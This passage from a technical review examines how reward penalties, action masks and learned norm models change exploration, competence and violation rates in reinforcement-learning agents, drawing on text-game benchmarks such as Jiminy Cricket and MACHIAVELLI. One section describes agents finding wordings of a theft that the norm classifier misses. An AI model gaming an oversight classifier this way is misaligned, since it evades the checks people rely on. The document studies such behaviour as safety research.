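Before it finds the treasure, a softmax agent with temperature 1 estimates the flagged action's value as −λ in each state, while walking away has a value of 0. The agent therefore takes the flagged action with probability 1 / (1 + e^λ), and it has to do this three times in a row to find the treasure. The last column gives the figures for the earlier ε-greedy agent, which takes a lower-rated action with probability 0.05.

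| Penalty per flagged step | Softmax: probability of each step | Softmax: episodes per discovery | ε-greedy: episodes per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 51 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 590 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 3.3 million | 8,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 11 trillion | 8,000 |

(With no penalty, the ε-greedy agent rates both actions equally and breaks the tie at random.)

With a penalty of 2, robbing still gives a positive return. The agent would collect 10 and lose 6, for a return of 4 without discounting or 2.7 with γ = 0.9. But it takes about 590 episodes on average to find the treasure by chance, compared with 8 without the penalty. If training stops after 200 episodes, the agent will probably be walking away at the gate. A designer might conclude that the penalty outweighed the reward, even though the agent has never seen the reward. With γ = 0.9, robbing remains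 the best policy for penalties up to just under 3, but at 2.9 the agent takes about 7,000 episodes to find the treasure.

These figures hold from the first episode for policy shaping, but for a reward penalty they hold only once the agent has learned to expect the penalty at all three points. An agent with a table can't learn all three before it finds the treasure, because it learns the penalty for forcing the chest only by forcing it. Once it has learned to expect a penalty at the gate and in the garden, its last choice is still 50/50, so a discovery takes about 141 episodes with a penalty of 2 and about 45,000 with a penalty of 5. A neural network might already expect a penalty at the chest from its experience with the gate and the key.

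The ε-greedy column shows that a designer can't predict a penalty's effect without knowing how the agent explores. Every increase in the penalty makes the treasure harder for the softmax agent to find. For the ε-greedy agent, a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 10, because either is enough to change which action it rates highest. Penalties below about 2.9 therefore hinder ε-greedy exploration more than softmax exploration, and larger ones hinder it less.

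The "deep sea" task, described in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), is a longer version of this problem that researchers use to test exploration methods. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid, drops one row at every step and chooses whether to move left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moving right at every step leads to a treasure with a reward of 1. The full run earns 0.99, but every other sequence earns zero or less (*Space-sampled Value Decay*, 2026). Until the agent has found the treasure, moving left looks best in every position.

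An agent that flips a coin at each step finds the treasure with probability 2^(−N), or once in 1,024 episodes for N = 10. If a penalty of a thousandth of a point per step has led an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 to rate moving right lower in all ten cells, it succeeds with probability 0.05¹⁰, or once in about 10 trillion episodes.

Osband and colleagues ran three algorithms on grids from N = 10 to N = 50, with 10,000 episodes each. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several value estimates and follows one of them for a whole episode, scored well. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes the original version of the task, in which the chest may hold a bomb instead of a treasure. An agent that plans its exploration learns which it holds within N episodes instead of an expected 2^N. A penalty therefore hides what lies behind it from agents that explore by adding noise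 to their choices, as all three of the exploration rules described earlier do, but it doesn't necessarily hide it from other agents. An agent that deliberately seeks out what it doesn't know would open the stranger's gate sooner, and so commit the violation sooner.

### What happens when the penalty grows

Huang and Ontañón compared penalties with a mask on invalid actions in a strategy game. The mask worked better than every penalty, and the size of the penalty made a large difference on the smallest map. The best possible return was 40.

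| Penalty per invalid action | Return | Share of training before the first reward | Share of training needed to solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.25 | 0.60% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.51% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.52% | 51% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.53% | Never |

A small penalty was better than none because it taught the agents to stop wasting moves. With a penalty of 1, the agents found their first reward as early as the others did, but early in training most of their moves were penalized and they rarely earned a point. By the end of training, they made no invalid selections but also earned no reward. These results are averages over four runs. Three full scores and one complete failure would give an average return of 30, so the difference between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 could be due to a single run.

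On the three larger maps, agents without any penalty did as badly as penalised ones. On the largest, the unpenalised agents spent about 198 of the 200 steps in a game trying to command units that didn't exist. The penalty stopped this, but agents failed on these maps mostly because they didn't learn from rare rewards, a problem the penalty couldn't fix and in some cases made slightly worse.

When a penalty outweighs everything else an agent has found, the agent tends to learn behavior that breaks no rules but earns nothing. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found that language-model agents stopped completing tasks when trained on a penalty alone. When the agents also received a reward for success, they worked well and committed few violations.

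Some training methods make the size of a penalty almost irrelevant. GRPO, a common method for language models, has the model attempt the same task several times. It then standardises the rewards within that group by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth breaks a rule and earns −λ. After standardisation the eighth attempt scores −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 100. In *TAP* (2026), multiplying the negative rewards by 4 or 8 barely changed what the agents learned. In the risky version of the task, most episodes still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked before acting. When no attempt in a group breaks a rule, the penalty has no effect, so training still rewards the attempts that skip the check.

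A penalty can also widen exploration. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two language-model agents that searched simulated scenes for an object. Their training differed only in a small penalty for revisiting places, worth one-fortieth of the reward for success. After 100 training steps, the penalised agent revisited places far less often and found the object more often. Its exploration widened before its success rate rose. A penalty drives an agent away from whatever triggers it, so penalising revisits leads the agent to explore new places. At the stranger's gate, a penalty has the opposite effect because it falls on the only action that leads somewhere new.

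### How a penalty spreads to states the agent has never visited

When the agent uses a neural network, a penalty in one state can also change what the agent does in states it has never visited. Zabounidis and colleagues describe how this happens with policy gradient methods in their suppression theorem, which may explain the failures in the strategy game.

These methods raise an action's score if the action does better than the agent's average and lower it if the action does worse. The difference is the *advantage*, A(s, a), the Q-value of the action minus the average Q-value of everything the policy might do in that state. The expected change in the score at a visited state is proportional to

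π(a | s) × A(s, a)

In the earlier example of the corridor and the staircase, suppose the network computes each score as a weighted sum of two features, "in a dungeon" and "on a staircase". The corridor has only the first feature, and the staircase has both. Each round of training in the corridor lowers the weight that connects "in a dungeon" to descending by, say, 0.1. This also lowers the score for descending at the staircase by 0.1, so after 50 rounds that score has fallen by 5.

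This total is the K in the bound given earlier, which holds at the new state s* if all n actions start out equally likely:

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

The changes in the actions' scores add up to zero, so the other actions' scores rise in total by as much as the score for descending falls. The denominator of the softmax formula therefore can't shrink, and the probability of descending falls at least as fast as e^(−K). But K grows more slowly as descending becomes rarer, because each update is proportional to the current probability of descending.

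The theorem requires that, in every state visited so far, the action does worse than some valid alternative by a clear margin. It also requires the new state to share features with the visited ones, so that a change in the weights affects it too. If the staircase shared no features with the corridor, nothing learned in the corridor would carry over.

The condition about alternatives, as Zabounidis and colleagues state it, is too weak to support their inference that the action has a negative advantage. Suppose four equally likely actions have Q-values of 10, 5, 0 and 0, and the one with a Q-value of 5 is invalid. It is clearly worse than the best action, but the average is 3.75, so its advantage is +1.25 and the update raises its score. The inference holds only if the action does worse than the agent's average.

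An action that does nothing almost always meets this stricter condition. It leaves the agent in the same state one step later, so its value is γ times the value of that state, which is slightly below average whenever there is any reward ahead. This also explains why suppression doesn't require a penalty. In one of the test games, invalid actions only wasted a turn.

If an entropy bonus has weight β and the largest possible reward is r_max, the floor that the bonus puts under this probability is

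exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

With a reward of 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, settings that Zabounidis and colleagues used for two of their agents, the guaranteed minimum probability is e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. To guarantee a probability of 1 in 100, β would have to be about 22. A bonus of that size would far outweigh the reward, and the agent would act almost at random. At ordinary settings, the guarantee therefore offers no protection, although the actual probability can be far higher than the minimum.

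### The staircase and the door

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the theorem in Craftax, a survival game with nine floors and 43 actions. To descend, the agent has to stand on a downward ladder after killing at least eight monsters on that floor. Typically only five to eight actions are valid at a time, and descending is almost never one of them early in training.

At the start of training, the agent descended with probability 1/43, or about 0.023, when it had the chance. Without a mask, this probability fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, during which the agent could hardly reach the deeper floors. With a mask that removed invalid actions, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

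The other test used a corridor of five rooms in MiniHack, where the agent needs to open doors on its way to a staircase. Without a mask, the probability that the agent would open a door when next to one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

The agents began using the suppressed actions more again once they had reached the right states often enough to learn what those actions were useful for. The table shows final returns in Craftax after a billion frames, averaged over four runs, for three kinds of network.

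| Network | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| Recurrent network | 36.7 | 38.3 |
| Hybrid with a transformer layer | 43.9 | 45.6 |

The mask raised the return by 13% for the simplest network and by about 4% for the other two. In a smaller version of Craftax, the hybrid did slightly better without it. In the MiniHack corridor, agents without a mask came close to the maximum return despite the suppression, with the help of an added bonus for exploration. (The masked agents' returns assume that the mask stays in place, and they collapsed without it.)

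The main drawback was therefore delay. To reach a return of 1.0, the hybrid needed 84% of its training frames without a mask and 63% with one, while the recurrent network needed 29% and 16%. This is an inconvenience in a project that can train for a billion frames, but with a tenth as many, the unmasked Craftax agent would have stopped training while descending was still suppressed.

The tests also support the condition about shared features. Zabounidis and colleagues measured how similar the network's internal features were in states where descending was valid and states where it wasn't. In one version, an unmasked agent also learned to predict which actions were valid. Its probability of descending recovered sharply between about 125 and 150 million frames, as the correlation between the two sets of features fell from about 0.75 to 0.3. Once the network's features distinguished ladders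 from ordinary ground, failed attempts to descend elsewhere no longer lowered the probability of descending on a ladder. The theorem assumes features that don't change during training, so it describes the initial drop in that probability better than the recovery.

### When the same thing happens to flagged actions

None of these experiments involved social norms, and unlike an invalid move, a norm violation can earn the agent reward. Applying the theorem to norms requires checking whether a flagged action does worse than the agent's average in every state the agent has visited.

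A reward penalty lowers the score of a violation as long as the agent hasn't discovered what the violation can earn. At the stranger's gate, opening the gate appears to be worth −2 and walking away is worth 0. If the agent still chooses each half the time, its average is −1, so opening the gate has an advantage of −1 and its score falls. The network may generalize this drop to the key and the chest before the agent has seen either. A softmax agent with a table would have an even chance of touching the chest on its first visit, but an agent with a network might already be less likely to touch it. The treasure would then be harder to find than the penalty alone would make it.

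After the discovery, the process can reverse. Forcing the chest is worth 8 even after the penalty, far above the agent's average there, so the theorem's assumption no longer holds and training raises that action's score. Shared parameters can also spread this increase, and the agent may become more willing to force chests that belong to other people and hold nothing.

The theorem also requires the action to do badly in *every* visited state, which fits some flagged actions much better than others. The actions most at risk are those that are usually wrong but occasionally necessary, much as descending is usually impossible but occasionally essential. In a game with a general "take" command, the norm model might flag it in a stranger's garden but not in the agent's own kitchen, so ordinary uses would keep raising its score while thefts lowered it. A "break" command is more at risk. If the agent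 has only had the chance to break windows and vases, it has lost points on each attempt and may be very slow to try the command on a frozen lock that it needs to open.

Policy shaping doesn't spread a penalty in this way, because it subtracts the penalty outside the network and only in states where the norm model flags the action. "Break" therefore keeps its learned value at the frozen lock. However, the agent gets less experience of breaking things, so it has to rely on what the network generalizes from other commands.

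The theorem covers only policy gradient methods with a fixed list of actions. The text-game agent of Hendrycks and colleagues instead learns Q-values, using one network to process the situation and another to process the text of each command. A penalty for "steal the lamp" could plausibly lower the agent's estimated value for "take the lamp", since the commands share words, but no proof establishes how far this effect would extend.

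## Norm models in text games: what they did to violations and competence

Much of the evidence on how a norm model affects a learning agent comes from Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures that Hendrycks and colleagues annotated. Infocom published the games in the 1980s, and each takes a person many hours to finish. Together they contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked every point where the player can do something morally significant, so the software can report each violation as it happens.

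Each violation has a severity from 1 to 3. Trespassing and attempted theft count as 1, theft as 2 and murder as 3. An agent's violation score is the total severity of its violations against others in one episode, so a score of 3 could mean one murder, or a theft and a trespass. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent collects.

The base agent samples commands from GPT-2's proposed list using a softmax over their Q-values. With policy shaping, it first subtracts 10 from the Q-value of each flagged command. This works almost like a mask unless every command on the list is flagged. The norm model was trained without the games' annotations, but an oracle version uses them directly to flag commands.

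The agents trained for 15,000 steps on eight copies of a game at once, with up to 100 commands per episode. Few agents of that time got far beyond a game's opening, so Hendrycks and colleagues started separate runs at five points along an expert's walkthrough, from the beginning to 80% of the way through. The results describe small models from that period. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the norm model's accuracy was only 63.4% on a hard set of moral questions.

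### Violations fell much more than completion

The table gives averages over the 25 games. For the trained agents, they cover the last 50 episodes of training.

| Agent | Violation score | Completion | Violations per point of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| Policy shaping, norm model | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| Policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Reward penalty, norm model | 2.15 | 3.68% | 0.58 |
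| Reward penalty, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% | 0.35 |
| Untrained agent | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that policy shaping with the norm model reduced violations by 64%, but the fall from 3.13 to 1.90 in their table is 39%. They may have divided the difference by 1.90 instead of 3.13, which gives 65%. They also tried a norm model that judges how pleasant a situation is, and report that it cut the most severe violations by 34% compared with the main norm model. Their numbers, 0.054 and 0.040, give a 26% fall, and the same mistake would explain the difference. The agent with this model had the highest completion of all, at 3.96%, but its overall violation score was 2.44, compared with 1.90 for the main norm model.

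The untrained agent picks from GPT-2's suggestions using a Q-network with random weights. Its violation score was only slightly lower than the base agent's, so learning to earn points probably wasn't the main cause of violations. Many seem to come from the suggestions themselves, which GPT-2 learned to write from people playing other games.

Policy shaping beat the reward penalty with every source of norms. But the comparison isn't fair, because policy shaping subtracted 10 and the reward penalty only 0.5. Under this agent's softmax rule, lowering a command's Q-value by 0.5 only reduces its odds to 61% of what they were. Subtracting an amount proportional to the norm model's raw score, with no threshold, lowered completion to 3.08% and left more violations than the version with a threshold.

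The agent with policy shaping had a lower violation rate than the base agent throughout training. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as progress on safe exploration. The early difference is expected, because policy shaping applies its Q-value penalty from the first command. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes a similar agent for MACHIAVELLI, another text-game benchmark. Predicted harm also lowers that agent's Q-values during training.

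### The averages hide large differences between games

With the oracle, average completion fell only from 3.68% to 3.52%, but the results for single games varied widely.

| Game | Base agent | Policy shaping, norm model | Policy shaping, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 5.32% | 6.49% | 2.57% |
| Plundered Hearts | 2.67% | 2.52% | 1.06% |
| Enchanter | 1.79% | 3.57% | 3.40% |
| Zork III | 12.19% | 11.26% | 15.47% |

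With the oracle, completion fell in 13 games, rose in 11 and stayed the same in one. Zork III has a large effect on the average. In the other 24 games, average completion fell from 3.33% to 3.02%, a relative drop of about 9%.

The drop in Zork I plausibly happened because the game rewards some violations. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) includes an excerpt in which the player breaks into a house and steals things. Reaching the kitchen earns points but also counts as a violation. An agent that never breaks in can't collect those points or anything else that depends on being inside, much like the agent at the stranger's gate.

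Some of the other differences are probably noise. Hendrycks and colleagues report 125 experiments per method, one for each starting point in each game. In Enchanter, completion doubled with the norm model. But when Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran the same agent with five random seeds, its completion averaged 1.72%, about the same as the base agent's.

The fall in violations was also uneven. The norm model lowered the violation score in 22 of the 25 games (23 according to the paper's text), but about half of the total fall came from Starcross and Moonmist. Without those two games, the average violation score fell by about 26%. In Starcross, the score dropped from 10.76 to 1.47, although neither agent earned any points there.

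### The agents saw too little of each game

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that norms can steer an agent "without sacrificing performance". This holds for the averages they measured, but the agents scored so low that there was little performance to sacrifice. In a game with 20 equal rewards, 4% completion is an average of less than one reward per episode.

In the expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are violations. If that rate applied independently to each of 20 rewards, the probability of earning the first without a violation would be 0.83, but the probability of earning all 20 without one would be 0.828²⁰, or about 0.02. This suggests that agents will often earn their first one or two rewards without meeting a conflict between points and norms, but will almost certainly meet one if they try to finish the game.

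This calculation overstates the problem if there are permitted alternatives. The experts were trying to finish quickly, so a slower route might avoid some of their violations. Violations also vary greatly between games. The walkthrough for Deadline, a detective story, contains no violations against others, while the one for Zork II has an average score of 37.6 across the five starting points.

However, the 17.2% covers only actions that directly earn points. Shi (2025), in *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents*, gives the example of a lantern in Zork I that the player has to steal to reach the next location. Taking it earns nothing immediately, but a player who enters the dark without a light soon fails. A norm against theft would therefore deprive the agent of points it would otherwise earn much later.

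The five starting points help only partly. They put the agents in later scenes, but from each one the agents still collected no more than about 5% of the remaining points. The expert has also already committed the violations needed to reach those scenes. An agent that starts Zork I at 60% presumably already has the lantern, so the norm can't stop the agent from taking it. With the oracle, completion fell from 3.57% to 3.12% for agents starting at the beginning and from 4.59% to 4.09% for those starting at 20%, but rose from 3.10% to 3.59% for those starting at 60%. This pattern is consistent with norms mostly blocking early steps, though single runs can't establish that.

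A better test could use newer language models such as GPT-5, which would regularly reach the scenes where a norm could hinder them. In *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), language models played the same 25 games and could return to any earlier point. GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through on average, and 70.0% with the official hint booklets, which let it finish five games. These figures count essential milestones instead of points, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The models also did no reinforcement learning within the games, and no norm model restricted them.

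### Changing the list of commands before learning starts

Since many violations seem to start with GPT-2's suggestions, an alternative is to change the suggestions. Ammanabrolu and colleagues did this with an agent called GALAD. They trained a GPT-2-sized model to propose commands, using transcripts of other text games, and gave less weight to examples that a norm model considered bad:

weight = λ × (1 − P(bad))

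With λ = 1, a command that the norm model rates as bad with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, so it influences the generator a tenth as much as a harmless one. The norm model was an 11-billion-parameter version of Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million moral judgements. It was too slow to run on every turn of a game, but it only had to score the examples once. Its input included the situation in which each command occurred, whereas the norm model of Hendrycks and colleagues received only the command.

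After that, GALAD learns to play by ordinary Q-learning, without a penalty. A harmful command can still appear on its list, but less often.

| Agent | Violation score | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Base agent with policy shaping | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| The same, with more data for the generator | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54% |
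| GALAD with a reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| GALAD with policy shaping by an oracle | 0.45 | 3.52% |
| GALAD trained towards harm | 2.20 | 3.49% |

These violation scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones. They leave out severity, because crowd workers often disagreed with the severity labels, and they include harm to the agent itself. Suspended also replaces Sherlock among the 25 games.

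GALAD had both the fewest violations of any agent without an oracle and the highest completion. The paper's headline figure of 25% less harm than the next best agent measures violations per point of completion. The violation score itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26.

Adding policy shaping or a reward penalty to GALAD made both results worse. Ammanabrolu and colleagues say this is because shaping makes the agent pursue two conflicting objectives, which adds noise to its training. They think it is easier to teach the generator beforehand which commands to avoid.

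Blocking commands seems to lower completion even when the flags are correct. With an oracle, whose flags match the annotations exactly, completion reached only 3.52%, about the same as with the fallible norm model. If the norm model's errors were the main problem, the oracle should have restored completion to about 3.76%. Blocking may lower completion because a blocked command still takes up a place on the list. If the generator proposes ten commands and policy shaping rules out four, the agent has six left, whereas a generator that avoids harmful commands can fill all ten places with usable ones.

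The large loss in completion with the reward penalty may have more to do with the penalty's size. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for a flagged action and found no loss of completion. Ammanabrolu and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the norm model's judgement, with a weight of 10. At that weight, even a fairly harmless command with a 5% chance of being bad would receive a penalty of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same as a flagged action in the Hendrycks experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate this effect, but Huang and Ontañón's strategy-game agents also failed when penalties were too large. Other researchers have tried penalties that adjust during training in the same text games.

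It is also unclear how much of GALAD's completion comes from its norms, because its generator learned from two datasets and the base agent's from only one. For the agents with policy shaping, the extra data raised completion from 3.39% to 3.62%, a gain nearly as large as GALAD's whole lead over the base agent. Settling the question would require an agent with the extra data and no norms, which the table doesn't include.

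To train an agent towards harm, the researchers reversed the weighting so that the generator preferred commands the norm model rated as bad. This agent completed 3.49% of the games, about the same as the base agent and less than GALAD. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that harmful behaviour isn't always useful and that altruism sometimes helps an agent make progress. The first conclusion fits the result, at least for the early parts of the games. But the reversed agent had a lower violation score than the base agent (2.20 against 2.35), so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a persistently harmful agent would do.

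### Fewer violations can mean less exploration

Violations can fall because an agent behaves better in the same situations, or because it gets into fewer situations where it could misbehave, as when it stands still in an empty room. Ammanabrolu and colleagues found that completion and violations rose together in most of the agents they compared, because exploring more gives an agent more chances to do harm. For example, the extra training data raised completion and also raised the violation score from 1.48 to 2.16, even though the agent used the same policy shaping.

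Both groups therefore also report violations per point of completion. In the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, the untrained agent has a lower violation score than the base agent (2.75 against 3.13) but more violations per point of completion (3.12 against 0.85), because it completes so little. The expert has by far the highest violation score but one of the lowest ratios.

The ratio corrects for progress but still depends on episode length. Hendrycks and colleagues found that agents earn most of their points early in an episode, while violations accumulate at a nearly constant rate. Suppose an agent earns 4 points of completion in its first 50 commands and nothing afterwards, and its violation score rises by 1 every 50 commands. The ratio is 1/4 = 0.25 if the episode ends after 50 commands and 2/4 = 0.5 if it ends after 100, although the agent is no less careful in the longer episode.

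Phan and colleagues extended GPT-5's games from 500 to 800 commands. Without hints, its progress rose from 37.8% to 41.2% and its total harm score rose from 17.2 to 26.2, but its harm score per 100 commands barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.3. The researchers recommend dividing harm scores by the number of commands when episodes differ in length.

To check whether the norm model's advantage came from doing less, Hendrycks and colleagues compared agents that stopped after different numbers of commands. The agent with the norm model still had fewer violations than a base agent that stopped earlier, so shorter play can't account for the whole improvement. But two agents can issue the same number of commands and earn the same points while one visits ten rooms and the other stays in three. Completion and episode length therefore can't distinguish better conduct from fewer opportunities for violations,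 but counting violations per opportunity would.

Changing Q-values alters where these agents go, as Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Dynamics*, a study of personality traits in the same games. They replaced the norm model with a classifier that detects whether a command expresses a given trait. The agent then raises or lowers the command's Q-value by a fixed amount. The clearest results came from openness, which covers curiosity and a taste for new experiences.

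| Agent | Commands per episode | Visit count | Average score in 15 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards openness | 57 | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| Not steered | 46 | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| Steered away from openness | 40 | 8.3 | 4.4 |

Lim and colleagues illustrate openness with a scene from Zork I, in which the player opens a window and climbs through it into new territory. A norm model could reasonably flag this as breaking into a house. A norm against trespassing may therefore also penalize curiosity, even if nobody intended it to.

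### Learning the task and the norms separately

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Stay Moral and Explore*, tried to avoid letting norms overrule the task completely. Their agent, MorAL, has a task policy, which learns Q-values from the game's rewards, and a moral policy, which is a GPT-2 model that also proposes the commands. The agent chooses by mixing the probabilities from the two:

π = (1 − λ) × π_task + λ × π_moral

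Suppose the task policy would steal the lantern with probability 0.9, the moral policy would steal it with probability 0.02, and λ is 0.5. An agent that mixes the two policies steals it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46. If the agent instead used only the task policy and subtracted 10 from the theft's Q-value, the probability would drop from 0.9 to about 0.0004. In the mixture, the moral policy can make a violation less likely but can't prevent one that the task policy strongly favours.

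The two policies learn alternately. As the agent plays, it saves its best episodes, those with the highest scores and, when scores tie, the fewest steps. At intervals, the moral policy trains to imitate the saved commands, with an objective that takes into account a norm model's immorality rating for each command. Shi argues that this avoids the need to choose a suitable penalty, which is hard when the game gives few rewards, and still allows violations that the game requires.

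The moral policy still influences exploration, both by affecting which command the agent chooses and by generating the list it chooses from, so the agent can't try a command that the policy stops generating. Imitating the best episodes also makes the agent more likely to repeat routes that have already worked. This can help when rewards are rare, because the agent can learn from a lucky success, but it may also keep the agent on a route that depends on a violation when a better one exists.

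Shi and colleagues tested MorAL on Jiminy Cricket games and reported that, in various games, it performed tasks better and took fewer immoral actions than earlier methods. Shi, Fang and colleagues later extended the approach in *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* with HuMAL, which learns an individual's values from a small amount of human feedback. The experiments with real people used the opening of Zork I and had four participants.

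### Small worlds where the agents can finish the task

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, built three text worlds small enough for agents to solve. They trained their norm model on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus badly. One agent used policy shaping, two multiplied the task reward by a factor based on the norm model's output, and a fourth learned from the task reward alone.

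In Playground World, a child gets ready for a sports game and never needs to misbehave. All four agents learned to earn the full reward. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route is shorter than the peaceful one. The agent without norms learned to prefer the violent route, while both agents with altered rewards almost always chose the peaceful one. The policy-shaped agent chose the peaceful route more often than not, but less consistently than those two, because the norm model misclassified some descriptions of peaceful actions. All four agents earned the full reward, because a permitted route led to it.

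Clerk World has no such route. The agent earns points by stamping forms in a post office, and each time it helps a customer or colleague, one form becomes worthless. The policy-shaped agent helped far more often than the others but earned only about 40% of the highest score any agent reached. This norm encourages good deeds instead of forbidding bad ones, but it conflicts with the task. The loss of competence is easy to see because agents can finish this game.

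The agents with altered rewards hardly helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the extra reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. A simpler reason may be that the formula multiplies the task reward by an approval factor. Helping earns no task reward, so these agents received no direct bonus for it. For the same reason, a violation that earned no task reward would have brought no penalty.

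## When the norm model flags the wrong actions

A norm model can mark a harmless action as a violation (a *false flag*), as happened with some peaceful actions in Superhero World, or fail to flag a violation (a *missed flag*). False flags give a learning agent less experience with harmless actions, and missed flags steer it towards the violations the model didn't flag.

### How each mistake affects learning

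At the stranger's gate, ringing the bell gives a return of 3.6, because the owner offers a reward. Suppose the norm model wrongly flags ringing the bell as a disturbance. A mask prevents the agent from ever ringing it, so its estimate of the return stays at the initial guess of 0, and it can't discover the mistake from experience. Under a reward penalty of 2, ringing is worth 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, so an agent that discovers the owner's offer will keep ringing. With a penalty of 5, ringing is worth −1.4, and the agent learns to walk away.

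Even a small penalty may keep the agent from ever discovering the offer. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes how penalties early in training discourage exploration, so the agent learns from a narrow set of states and becomes overly cautious. Resetting the agent can undo this caution, but in the paper's experiments it also caused many more failures during training.

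Missed flags have the opposite effect. Suppose an apple at the market stall is worth 4, and the norm model flags "steal an apple" but not "pocket an apple". Policy shaping with λ = 10 gives the two commands adjusted values of −6 and 4, so the agent learns to pocket apples. Because the agent tries many commands and repeats those that earn reward, it tends to find the ones the norm model misses. If there are ten ways to word the theft and the norm model misses each independently with probability 0.1, the probability that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

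False flags compound along a route. If a mask wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, independently of each other, a route of 20 necessary steps stays open with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At an error rate of 10%, the probability falls to 12%. Alternative wordings make the route much more likely to stay open. If either of two commands works for each step, a 5% error rate blocks both with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and the whole route stays open with probability of about 95%.

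In practice, the errors are not independent. A norm model that reads only the command gives "take rope" the same score every time, so a mask blocks it in every situation or in none. If the 20 steps use only eight different commands, the mask allows the whole route with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. If the mask blocks any of the eight, the agent can't complete the route in any episode.

### Most flags can be wrong

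Hendrycks and colleagues' norm model was 63.4% accurate on the hard moral questions. They also tested it in the games by generating 100 commands at each step of the expert walkthroughs and comparing the model's scores with their annotations. A randomly chosen violation scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless command 72.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then set the threshold so that the model flagged 10% of the harmless commands.

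Violations are usually rare, so a norm model that wrongly flags 10% of harmless commands can produce more false flags than correct ones. If five of 100 commands are violations and the model catches three of them, it also flags about ten of the 95 harmless commands.

The classifiers in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* show the same imbalance. Each detects one kind of violation in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of choices. The killing classifier catches 94% of killings, but its reported scores imply that only about 11% of the choices it flags involve killing. For stealing, the share is about 6%. The researchers accept this because they consider a missed violation worse than excessive caution. That preference is reasonable for an agent that has finished training, which loses only points when a false flag diverts it. An agent still in training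 also loses whatever it would have learned from the harmless choice.

The results from Jiminy Cricket show little damage from false flags. Completion was no higher with the oracle, which raised no false flags by the annotators' standard, than with the norm model. However, these agents earned so few rewards that they needed few correct steps in a row, so false flags had less chance to block their progress. Some of the norm model's missed flags may also have helped them score.

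The effect of missed flags is easier to see. The oracle lowered the violation score by 3.00 points and the norm model by only 1.23, so about 60% of the violations that correct flags could have prevented remained.

### Why a threshold helps exploration

In the version of policy shaping without a threshold, Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted ten times the norm model's raw score from each command's Q-value.

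| Method | Completion | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3.08% | 2.42 |
| Threshold | 3.64% | 1.90 |

The raw scores did worse on both measures, and completion was lower in 18 of the 25 games. To see how this can happen, suppose the agent chooses among three commands with the same Q-value, using softmax with a temperature of 1. The threshold is 0.39, as in the experiment, but the scores are made up.

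| Command | Norm model's score | Probability with raw scores | Probability with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the mailbox | 0.05 | 92% | 50% |
| Light a match | 0.30 | 8% | 50% |
| Take the wallet (theft) | 0.60 | 0.4% | 0.002% |

Lighting a match is harmless, but an imperfect norm model gives it a somewhat higher score than opening the mailbox. When the penalty is based on raw scores, that small error leads to a penalty of 3 for lighting the match and 0.5 for opening the mailbox, so the agent rarely lights a match. If a puzzle needed five such commands in a row, with the same three kinds of option at each step, the agent would succeed about once in 400,000 attempts, compared with once in 32 if the threshold were used. The threshold ignores differences between scores below 0.39, where much of the variation is likely to be noise.

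Raw scores also produce penalties that are too small for violations the norm model is uncertain about. The theft in the example receives a penalty of 6 instead of 10, so the agent commits it more than 100 times as often.

A threshold makes errors near the cutoff have a larger effect on the penalty. The agent receives the full penalty for a harmless command that scores 0.40 but none for one that scores 0.38. The threshold also discards information about severity, so when every command is flagged, the agent can't use the scores to choose the mildest.

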